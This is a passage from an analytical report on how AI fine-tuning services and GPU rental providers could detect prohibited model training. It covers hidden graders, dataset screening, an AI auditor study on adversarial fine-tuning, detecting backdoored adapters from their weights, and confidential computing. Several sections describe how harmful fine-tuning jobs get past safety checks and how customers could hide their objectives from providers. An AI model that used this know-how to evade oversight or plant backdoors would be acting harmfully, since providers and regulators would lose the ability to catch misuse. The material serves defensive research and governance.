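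Thinking Machines also publishes a custom loss for multiple-choice questions, and its purpose is even easier to infer. The example question is about the capital of France, and the loss compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. If the model initially gave the four letters equal probability, the weights would be +0.75 for B, which is Paris, and −0.25 for each of the others. Anyone who saw these weights could tell which answer the customer wanted without seeing the code.

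The command adds an extra pass through the model, which raises the computation needed by half, and a step can take up to three times as long. Customers do not need the command to keep a grader private, because the built-in importance-sampling loss accepts advantages that customers have already computed.

A customer can also train a model to imitate another model, called the teacher, through the built-in cross-entropy loss. In Thinking Machines' example, the customer sends 20 candidate tokens for each position, weighted by the probability the teacher gave each one. The provider could easily recognise the method because the weights add up to 1 at every position. Identifying the teacher would be harder if it ran on the customer's own machines, but in this example it runs on Tinker, so Thinking Machines would know which model it is.

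### Four answers and a private grader

Suppose a reader asks the library about a book that is six days late. The model writes four replies, and the library's grader checks the fine in each against a price list that the library has not uploaded. The grader scores the replies 1, 0, 0 and 1.

The main reinforcement learning scripts that Thinking Machines distributes use the group's average score as the baseline. The average here is 0.5, so the four advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The library attaches each advantage to the tokens of its reply and sends both to the server.

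The provider can see the email, all four replies and which two the library favoured, but not why it favoured them. Suppose the two favoured replies state a fine of £1.20 and open with a thank-you, while the others state £2.40 and don't. The grader might be rewarding the correct fine or good manners. Someone who knew the library's prices could guess which, but the data from this one step fits both explanations.

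Subtracting the average also removes information. Scores of 100, 99, 99 and 100 would produce the same four advantages, so the provider cannot tell whether the lower-scoring replies were terrible or nearly perfect. If all four replies received the same score, every advantage would be zero, whether that score was high or low. The version of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement method, in the online RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* also divides by the group's standard deviation, which hides the scale of the scores too. The library's advantages would become +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 10, 0, 0 and 10. With Microsoft's endpoint grader, by contrast, the provider receives the unadjusted scores.

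An advantage can also combine several aims. Thinking Machines suggests that customers who want to penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, or to adjust for the length of its answers, do so in the reward. A reply might then get a low advantage because it was wrong, unlike the original model's writing, or long.

For many jobs, the missing explanation matters little. If a model is learning to write instructions for making a weapon, an inspector can recognise the goal from the replies and their positive advantages. A private grader hides much more when the replies mean little on their own. Suppose a company trains a model to write lists of control settings for a small aircraft, and a flight simulator on the company's computer scores each list. The provider sees rows of numbers, some of them favoured, and can't tell from these alone whether the simulator is testing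 how evenly a crop sprayer covers a field or how accurately a drone hits a moving vehicle.

### The same division at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI divides the work in the same way as Thinking Machines' Tinker. It offers a "Tinker-compatible training client", with the same command for custom losses and the same overhead. Compatible commands make it easier for a customer to change providers. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* says that the loss function runs on the customer's machine while the passes through the model run on remote GPUs. Its product announcement, *Own your intelligence*, presents the customer's control over "loss or reward, data, and environment" as a reason to buy. Baseten's *Loss functions* lists a similar set of built-in losses for its own training API.

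Fireworks AI's published examples show what the server can learn even when the customer calculates the loss locally. In one, for direct preference optimisation (a standard form of preference tuning), the customer sends a pair of replies, and the loss compares how much the model's probability of each has changed since training began. At the start, neither probability has changed, and with the example's default setting the gradients are equivalent to weights of +0.05 on every token of the preferred reply and −0.05 on every token of the rejected one. The server receives no label marking the preferred reply, but it can identify that reply from the signs.

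Another example uses GRPO with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Its formula converts the library's four advantages into weights of 0.12475 for the favoured replies and −0.12525 for the others. Without the penalty, the weights would all be the same size. An engineer who recognised the formula could add up the four weights, get −0.001, and infer the strength of the penalty, which is 0.001 in Fireworks AI's code. The engineer could then work back to the advantages, but would still not know how the library scored the replies.

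Fireworks AI also sells managed reinforcement jobs, for which it normally receives the grader. Fireworks AI's *Evaluators* describes the grader as code that scores each output from 0 to 1. The customer uploads it before training starts. Customers with private databases or internal services can instead have Fireworks AI use a web service they control to produce the answers. Fireworks AI may therefore hold a customer's whole grader in one job and only a set of gradients in the next, so a rule that named the company but not the product would be too vague.

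### Rebuilding a grader from its results

A provider that kept the data from many steps could try to rebuild a private grader from comparisons between replies, much as companies already train models to predict human preferences. Each group of replies supplies several comparisons. In the library's group, each of the two favoured replies beat each of the two others, which makes four pairs. If a job ran for 500 steps with 100 emails in each, and every group split evenly, the provider would collect 200,000 pairs. *SALUTE*'s preference tuning used a dataset of about 19,000 pairs.

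The provider could fit a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs. The model gives each reply a hidden score and sets the probability that one reply beats another at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. A reply that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88 percent of the time. The model could also score replies that the customer never submitted. An engineer could give it two replies that differed only in the thank-you, then two that differed only in the fine, and see which difference changed the score.

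This should work well for a simple, consistent rule that depends on the text, though that is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result. It will probably work less well on harder cases. The comparisons cover only replies the model happened to write, and as training succeeds, more groups contain replies that all score the same and so supply no comparisons. A rule that applied to one email in 10,000 would come up about five times in the whole job, too rarely for the fitted model to learn it reliably.

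A customer could make the objective harder for the provider to infer by adding random noise to the advantages. Training can tolerate some noise because errors tend to cancel out over many replies, though progress would be slower. The provider could also average out the noise, so noise alone would probably not hide a simple rule for long. Mixing several unrelated tasks into one job might work better, because the provider would first have to separate them.

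Some graders also use information that is absent from the text. The rebuilt grader could learn that £1.20 was a good answer for a book six days late and, after enough emails, the library's prices. With the aircraft settings, it might learn to predict which lists of numbers would score well in the simulator. Even if its predictions were accurate, they might not reveal whether the simulator contained a field or a moving vehicle.

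## Screening datasets and testing tuned models

The third premise of the argument for monitoring hosted services is that the material a provider receives reveals prohibited adaptation. A provider can look for signs of it in the training examples, the tuned model's behaviour, and the changes to the weights. Microsoft and OpenAI already check the examples and the behaviour automatically, but they designed these checks to catch models that produce harmful text, which is easier than working out what a customer wants a model for.

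### Two checks on a managed job

Dataset screening comes before training. While importing the customer's file, Microsoft checks it for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and asking them to fix the data.

After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft's software holds a simulated conversation with the model, as it does when testing base models, and measures how often the replies contain the same four kinds of harm. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters for ordinary use.

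OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories. Seven roughly correspond to Microsoft's four: two for hate, two for self-harm, two for sexual content and one for violence. The other six are threatening harassment, instructions for illicit acts such as shoplifting, propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI suggests using this information to decide what to retrain, but it would be almost as useful to a dishonest customer.

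OpenAI also screens training files, although its guide to supervised fine-tuning describes only the test of the finished model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted a message rejecting a file because it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that the screen allows some. Neither company's guide gives a figure for any threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what proportion of bad examples is allowed.

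AWS gives less detail about Bedrock. Its abuse detection page mentions automated tests of a tuned model's responses against the base model developer's licence terms and policies, but only in a warning that customers may have to pay for jobs that fail. The page lists no categories or thresholds for these tests and describes no screening of training files. AWS may also share anonymised classifier results with the developer, so a company such as Meta could learn that violations involving its models were rising, but not who was responsible. Google's tuning software summarises the dataset for the customer, as described earlier, but the summary doesn't assess whether the data is safe.

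Microsoft's and OpenAI's categories mostly describe harmful content. The library's emails about overdue books would pass all of them. The lists of control settings for a small aircraft would very probably pass too, whether the simulator was testing a crop sprayer or an armed drone, because rows of numbers contain no hate or violence. A model can therefore serve a prohibited purpose, such as military use, without producing text that fails these tests.

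The provider also needs time to test the tuned model before the customer can use it. A managed job allows this because the provider decides when to release the model. With a training API, the customer can use the model while it is still being trained. On Tinker, for example, a customer doing reinforcement fine-tuning reads the model's answers throughout training. Thinking Machines could test the model at intervals, but the customer might already have used it or downloaded the weights by the time it failed a test.

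### Wrongful blocks

Customers complain on public forums that these checks have stopped harmless jobs. The complaints show that wrongful blocks probably happen, but not how often. Someone who has just lost $500 has more reason to post than someone with a harmful model that passed, who has good reason to stay quiet. The posts also don't show how many jobs went through without trouble, and readers can rarely check whether the data was as harmless as its owner believed.

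Some of these failures were software faults, which left customers without a usable model and without showing whether it was harmful. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several OpenAI customers reported that training had finished but the safety test had crashed, with an error naming a category such as hate. One was tuning a small model on data unrelated to those categories. A reply announced that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a repeat, and advised customers to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. Another customer then reported the same error on new models. The same fault or a similar one returned in February 2026, when *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* described a completed job lost to an internal error. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reported reproducing the crash three times on two base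 models.

Other customers disputed their verdicts. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a model trained to plan data analyses, which passed the evaluations. A second run with the same dataset, settings and random seed produced a model that failed. The same reply about an update appeared on OpenAI's forum, which suggests that something had changed at OpenAI rather than in the data. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer said that OpenAI had failed a $500 run for "harassment" although the training data taught a specialised programming language.

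Customers cannot reliably predict these verdicts with the public tools. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, OpenAI's support staff advised a customer to check training data first with the company's moderation API. The customer had done so at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI had also accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for newer models. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar case. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* describes a customer of Microsoft's service who removed every conversation that OpenAI's tool flagged, but the file still failed.

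### An auditor with the dataset and both models

Missed cases are harder to find than wrongful blocks, because nobody complains about them. A dataset can pass an example-by-example screen and still produce a harmful model. This can happen by accident, because data that weakens a model's safety training often looks benign (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and make a model misaligned in another, so a provider may misjudge data it inspects in isolation.

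In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how well an AI auditor could find adversarial fine-tuning jobs using different parts of what a provider holds. Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a service that could use such an auditor.

The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to create eight harmful models, using attacks from earlier research, and five benign models, using ordinary datasets. The benign datasets covered general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. The attacks got past the service's existing checks, and the team confirmed that all eight harmful models would comply with harmful requests put to them in the right form.

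OpenAI's moderation API flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged 10.75 percent of the examples in HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful answers used to tune one of the benign models. One flagged passage was a reflection on why people fear death. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted HelpSteer, so its screen seems to accept some data that the moderation API flags and reject some that the API passes.

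The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with instructions to investigate a job and give it a risk score from 0 to 10. Depending on the setting, it could use some or all of these tools:

- view training examples one at a time, or read another model's summary of the whole file;
- put the same question to the base model and the tuned model;
- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests;
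- run a tailored version of the benchmark, with the requests reworded to suit what it had found in the data;
- write and run Python code.

The team ran 20 audits of each model in each tool setting, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. A provider using the auditor would pick a threshold and block any job that scored at or above it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign-model audits that reach the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of harmful-model audits that do. The last column below gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), roughly the chance that a random audit of a harmful model scores higher than a random audit of a benign one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

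| Tools available to the auditor | Caught at 0% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
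| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An auditor that could only question the models did barely better than guessing. Several of the harmful models behave normally unless a request takes a particular form, and an auditor without the data has little chance of finding that form. Access to the dataset alone raised detection from 1.4 to 23.1 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Its lead over the standard benchmark at that rate was small, since it caught the harmful model in 37 audits instead of 31, but the AUROC also favours the dataset.

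The data is probably more useful than its own row suggests, because the auditor can use it to decide what to ask the model. With the dataset and the tailored benchmark, the auditor could test the model the way an attacker would use it, and caught 47.7 percent. That supports the argument for watching hosted services, since a company that saw only the finished model would have to guess what to ask. But every combination of tools in the study included the dataset, so the results do not show how much a well-equipped auditor would lose without it.

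Extra tools also give the auditor more reasons to flag benign models. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The auditor treated the protein dataset as false medical information, and the teaching examples of insecure code could help someone attack software. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave. Letting the auditor question the model as well as read the dataset therefore raised some benign scores along with the harmful ones, and detection at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 23.1 to 20.3 percent. Whether these benign models count as false positives depends on the rule being enforced. A rule about dangerous models should cover one that has accidentally lost some of its safety training, but a rule about customers' intentions should not.

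The strangest result in the table is the jump from 4.2 to 56.2 percent when the auditor could run Python. Without Python, a few benign audits apparently received the very highest scores, so any threshold that excluded them also excluded most of the harmful audits. The jump overstates how much Python helped, since AUROC is the same in both settings and the auditor catches almost the same share at 5 percent false positives.

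The headline figure of 56.2 percent is just as fragile. With all tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught 90 of the 160 harmful audits and wrongly flagged one benign audit. With a threshold of 10, it flagged no benign audits but caught only 10 harmful ones. If one more benign audit had scored 9, a provider allowing at most 1 percent false positives would have had to raise the threshold to 10 and would have caught only 6.2 percent of harmful audits.

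The 1 percent false positive rate comes from a single wrongly flagged audit out of 100. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. They are not independent, because they cover only five models, each audited 20 times, and repeating an audit of the Kashmiri model does not test the auditor on a model trained on legal contracts. If we count models instead of audits, even a perfect record on five benign models would be consistent with wrongly flagging up to 45 percent of benign jobs. A provider would need to test about 300 different benign models, with none flagged, to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. However, some of the five models were deliberately difficult cases, so the auditor might do better on ordinary customers' jobs.

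Even a true false-positive rate of 1 percent would be a problem if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are harmful. An auditor with the reported performance would catch 56 of the harmful jobs and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about one flag in 19 would be right. That might be accurate enough for choosing jobs to examine more closely, but not for blocking customers automatically.

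In another experiment, auditors could only inspect the dataset and question the models. Ten auditors examined each job, and an eleventh read their findings, investigated further and gave the final score. Repeating the audit in this way raised the detection rate with no false positives from 5.6 to 49.4 percent. A single audit with these two tools took about 24 steps and cost around $1, while the tuning job cost $120 on average. Eleven audits would cost roughly a tenth as much as the job, which a provider could plausibly afford.

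Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models available in late 2026, so an auditor built on a current model could probably recognise more of these attacks, though it might also find more weaknesses in benign models. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary might succeed. Because the auditor is software, a provider could use it without letting an employee open the customer's file, but a provider that used another company's model would have to send customer data to that company.

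### Reading the change in weights

When a job ends, the provider always has the weight changes as further evidence. Thinking Machines may never receive the library's grader, but it has the adapter that the grader helped to produce. Several research teams have tried to use such weight changes to infer what a model learned.

The change to one grid of weights is ΔW, the tuned weights minus the original ones. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits it into simpler parts:

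ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

When the model's internal state resembles the pattern v₁, the first part pushes the layer's output in the direction u₁, and σ₁ measures how strongly. The parts are ordered by size, so the first few contain the largest effects of training. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 parts for each grid.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the directions in which fine-tuning changes a model's weights most often correspond to newly learned behaviours. Their monitor records how strongly ordinary text activates each of these directions and flags any text outside that range. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of the prompts that used the trigger, with under 1 percent false positives. Results varied more on three models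 trained to forget a subject, where it detected 36 to 95 percent of the questions about that subject. The monitor works only while the model is running, so a provider could use it on a tuned model it hosts, but not on one whose weights the customer has downloaded.

A provider could check an adapter for backdoors without running it, using the method in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). The method reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, including the share of the total change that lies in its largest part. If the singular values, which measure the size of each part, are 6, 1 and 1, that share is 75 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for values of 3, 3 and 2. A backdoor tends to concentrate the change because it teaches the model one simple rule. After training on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, the detector correctly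 sorted all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three small model families. But the test backdoors were of the same kinds as those in training, and the team assumed an attacker who was not trying to evade the detector.

These methods can find that something is hidden, but not what the customer was trying to do. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, came closer by trying to identify the objective that produced an adapter. Among 38 adapters for a model with three billion weights, a simple classifier perfectly separated ordinary fine-tuning from preference tuning that made the model less harmless, and from preference tuning that made it less helpful. The test sets were tiny, with only five adapters in the hardest comparison. The result also depended entirely on the training method. When Paul tested adapters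 made with a different method, the classifier rated all of them healthier than every adapter it had learned to recognise as bad. A hosted service that offers several training methods would need a separately trained detector for each.

Another approach is to make the tuned model describe its own training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 4,760 small weight changes, each teaching a model to bring up a particular topic after a secret trigger. They used 4,660 of them to train a second adapter that made the tuned model name its topic when asked. On the 100 they had held back, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when they asked the model without the second adapter. They also trained an adapter to make models summarise news stories they had been trained on, but an adapter trained for one task was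 essentially useless for the other.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a model with 70 billion weights and trained an adapter on hundreds of tuned models with more varied behaviours. An investigating AI with their adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 percent of attempts on a benchmark of 56 models, against 53 percent with the next-best tool. They also tested nine models tuned with attacks designed to be hard to detect from the training data. Their software made five attempts on each model, with five guesses per attempt. At least one guess was right in 57.8 percent of these attempts, and the software guessed right at least once for seven of the nine models.

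That figure is not comparable to the very similar 56.2 percent that Egler and colleagues reported, because they limited false positives to 1 percent and Shenoy and colleagues set no such limit for this test. Shenoy and colleagues also report that their adapter often describes behaviours a model does not have. A provider could use the adapter's answers as leads to investigate, but would need other evidence before accusing a customer.

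*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) addressed purpose more directly by comparing the weight change with a written brief of what the tuning was meant to do. The briefs asked for a model better at writing code for web requests, but some of the tuned models also had a backdoor that sent those requests to a different address. For each model, a script wrote a one-page summary of the words the weight change affected most, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the summary and the brief. One revealing line showed that the change made the model more likely to write "invalid" where an address should have ended in "test".

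GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 percent. This false-positive rate, based on 320 separately trained clean models, is much more reliable than one based on five. When the brief permitted the change of address, it flagged only 1 of the same 47 models. An inspector has to make this kind of judgement because the same adaptation can be legitimate for one customer and prohibited for another.

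The method failed to detect backdoors in adapters, which is a serious weakness for hosted services because many of their customers train adapters. Bulut's main tests changed all the weights in the model's layers. When he tested 48 backdoored adapters, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them from the weights. The adapters had not changed the part of the model that supplied the more revealing half of the page. The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues worked on adapters, but it had first been trained on 100 backdoored examples, and it could not identify what a backdoor did.

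Running the model worked better. Bulut gave the original and tuned models six ordinary coding tasks with reference answers and listed the words that tuning had made more likely. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. A provider can easily run this comparison because it has both models, but the tasks must be similar to the ones the backdoor affects. The training data is an obvious place to find them.

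Bulut worked mainly with a model of 270 million weights, did not test attackers who knew the method, and assumed that the brief was truthful. In his scenario, the brief comes from a team that has paid for a model and wants to know whether the supplier has tampered with it. At a hosted service, the brief would have to come from the customer under inspection, who could leave out the prohibited purpose or describe the change as intended.

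## What a provider of rented GPUs can observe

Screening a dataset requires access to the training data, and testing a tuned model requires access to the model. A company that only rents out GPUs normally has neither, though it still learns something about every customer, such as their power use and billing history. If that information were enough to identify prohibited fine-tuning, there would be little reason to single out hosted services.

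### The landlord's records

*Governing Through the Cloud* lists the information that compute providers collect, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six of them. Providers already need most of this information for billing and maintenance.

| Record | Typical contents | What it can reveal about a tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Who is paying, unless the details are false |
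| Hardware | Type and number of processors, and how they are connected | The largest job that would fit |
| Hours | When the rental began and ended | An upper limit on the amount of computation |
| Power draw | Electricity used by each machine over time | When the processors were busy |
| Network volumes | Data moving in, out and between machines | Large transfers, such as a download of a model's weights |
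| Storage volumes | Disk space in use | A rough limit on the size of the data and models |
| Processor readings (some landlords) | How busy each processor and its memory are | Whether the pattern resembles training |

Customers can hardly falsify which GPUs they rent or for how long, because the provider supplies both the GPUs and the time on them. They can more easily give a false name, which is one reason for proposals to make providers verify their customers' identities.

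A provider of rented GPUs does not normally inspect the customer's dataset, objective, base model or tuned weights, though all four may be in the customer's files and memory on the provider's machines during the run. *Workload Intelligence* (2025) describes cloud customers' work as largely opaque to the platform, which typically learns little more than the type of virtual machine the customer chose.

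If the library tuned its model on a rented GPU, the provider might record a 64-gigabyte download, an hour or two of heavy power use and a much smaller upload. A model with 32 billion weights stored at two bytes each would be that size, but so would many other files. The provider could easily miss the training data, since 10 million tokens of English text take up only about 40 megabytes. The records would be almost the same if a customer trained on 10 million tokens of weapons manuals instead.

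The customer's name may be the provider's best clue to what the GPUs are being used for. A provider that rented three GPUs to Hanwha Systems, the defence company whose staff worked on *SALUTE*, might reasonably suspect a military project, but Hanwha could also be training a model for routine office work such as sorting expense claims.

### Unable to look, or promising not to

In an ordinary rental, the provider can usually access customer data, and it is mostly policy that keeps it from doing so. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that cloud providers do not access this data without permission unless they need to do so to keep the machines working or the law compels them. On a virtual machine, the provider runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee,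 Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a curious cloud provider with this level of access could easily inspect a customer's training data and weights.

A customer can instead rent a "bare metal" machine and control all the software on it. The provider then has no hypervisor through which to observe the machine, although it still controls the network and the building. It could still read the customer's data, but only through a deliberate intrusion, which is harder than opening a file.

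Disk encryption prevents the provider from reading stored files if only the customer has the key. But the training software has to decrypt the text, and a provider that runs a hypervisor could copy it from the machine's memory during the run.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the technique originally protected only work on a computer's main processor, and that Nvidia extended it to GPUs with its Hopper generation of chips. A protected training run works roughly as follows:

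1. The main processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The customer checks this record, a step called attestation, before sending any data.
3. Data travels between the main processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another, in encrypted form.
4. The GPUs decrypt the data and train on it inside the protected environment.

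Nvidia says that confidential computing keeps the host operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's server administrators from accessing the data and the model. If the hardware works as designed, customers don't have to rely on the provider's promise not to look. Large providers already offer the option. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) used a cloud machine of this kind and notes that Google Cloud supports them, and Lee and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure does too.

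Estimates of how much confidential computing slows training differ widely. Lee and colleagues found that it made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Sending fewer, larger batches of data between the GPUs reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about threefold. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent on eight newer B200 GPUs at ordinary 16-bit precision. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they also used different models and divided the work among the GPUs differently.

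Both teams traced the overhead mainly to encrypting traffic between GPUs. A job that fits on one GPU has no such traffic, so hiding a small fine-tuning job probably adds relatively little overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of less than 1 percent on a single GPU with well-configured software, though they were running a finished model rather than training one.

Confidential computing disables the detailed profiling tools that show which operations a GPU is performing, but the provider can still measure power draw, hours of use and network traffic volume. Neither team tested whether the protection would withstand an attack. Lee and colleagues explicitly excluded side channels, which are physical traces, such as power use or magnetic emissions, that leak information about a computation.

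The same technology could also help an inspector. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a customer could use attestation to prove whether a run used a particular dataset, without showing anyone the data. This would require the customer's cooperation, and nobody had fully validated it in commercial use when the paper appeared in 2024.

### Managed clusters

Some customers rent a managed cluster, a group of machines on which the provider also runs the scheduler that assigns jobs to processors. The provider often supplies standard training software too. The customer still writes the training program and controls the data, so this arrangement falls between renting bare GPUs and using hosted fine-tuning.

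A scheduler starts jobs on specific machines, so its records may include a job's name and the command that launched it. A command that named Qwen3-32B as the base model and a folder called "field-manuals" as the data would reveal much more than a power trace. But the provider would learn this only because the customer chose informative names, and a customer who wanted to hide the subject of the data could call the folder "data" instead.

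On other managed platforms, providers can see much less. *LLMPrism* (2025), by Jiang, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, describes a training platform whose engineers knew which machines each customer had rented but not which jobs were running on them. To diagnose slow jobs without asking customers for private details, the researchers used the network's records of each transfer's time, destination and size.

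GPUs working on the same job exchange data, so the software grouped those that communicated. From one minute of traffic among 2,880 GPUs, it identified 19 training jobs, which the team confirmed with the internal customers running them. In a test on 1,024 GPUs, it also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent. The provider could therefore learn a lot about how a large job ran, but nothing about what the model was learning.

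The method would miss many fine-tuning jobs. Traffic between GPUs inside one machine never reaches the network switches that produce these records, and a small fine-tuning run may need only one machine.

### Recognising training from the outside

Workload classification means identifying the type of work a processor is doing. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference (running a finished model), but it made no such claim for fine-tuning. It cited classifiers that had identified a model's architecture (the general design of its network) with 95 percent accuracy, but warned that a 5 percent error rate could be too high if errors led to false reports to a regulator.

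Those classifiers were trained on data from jobs run on a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released about a minute of GPU readings from each of 3,430 such jobs for researchers to sort into 26 architectures. A classifier trained on these labels could recognise a type of model, but it would have no labelled examples to learn what the training data was about.

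More recent studies test whether a GPU is training a model at all, which is closer to what an inspector would want to know. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use.

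Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3.1 percent of the other work as training, so a provider with 10,000 GPUs doing other work would have about 300 false alarms at any moment. The training runs included 42 that used low-rank adapters, along with other fine-tuning and training from scratch. Rahman and Tajdari put all of these in one class, so the classifier could not identify the kind of training.

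In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the GPU by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampling the current ten million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

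This is good evidence that a GPU provider could distinguish fine-tuning from inference, because the training recordings were of full fine-tuning and adapter training on existing models. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update at the end of each step, which does not happen during inference. But the team made sure that every training recording included at least one complete update. In a real job with long steps, a five-second recording might fall between updates, so a provider would need to record for longer. The team also tested only one GPU, and a provider would have to fit and maintain a probe on every machine it wanted to monitor.

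Both teams tried to disguise training as other work. Unfamiliar disguises were harder to detect, especially with adapters, but detection improved after the teams trained their classifiers on disguised examples.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) showed that timing and memory measurements can indicate that a GPU is active even when an inspector trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power trace alone sets only a weak limit on how much computation a machine could have done, because the energy needed for each operation varies. A provider may therefore be able to recognise training from its power draw without knowing how much training took place.

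| Study | Evidence | Separates fine-tuning from inference? | Separates fine-tuning from small-scale pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* | GPU readings | No; the labels are architectures | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Network traffic between machines | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU readings, once a second | Yes, as part of a general training class | No; both are in the same class |
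| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | Yes | Not tested; no separate pre-training class |

None of these studies tested whether the subject of the training data can be identified. An attempt would probably have little success, because a model performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications on any two texts of the same length. If the library's emails and a set of weapons manuals contained the same number of tokens, training on either would use about the same amount of time, memory and network traffic.

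Physical traces do depend somewhat on the content, however. The energy a multiplication uses depends slightly on the numbers involved. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that recovered models' architectures and weights from side channels. Other attacks targeted a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and reconstructed users' text by observing which sub-networks handled each token. Recovering the subject of a tuning run may therefore be possible in principle. But a provider that did this would be spying on the customer's data as much as if it had opened the file, and opening the file would be far easier on an ordinary virtual machine.

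### The size of a tuning run

A landlord that knows a GPU is training might hope to distinguish fine-tuning from pre-training by the size of the job. The usual estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

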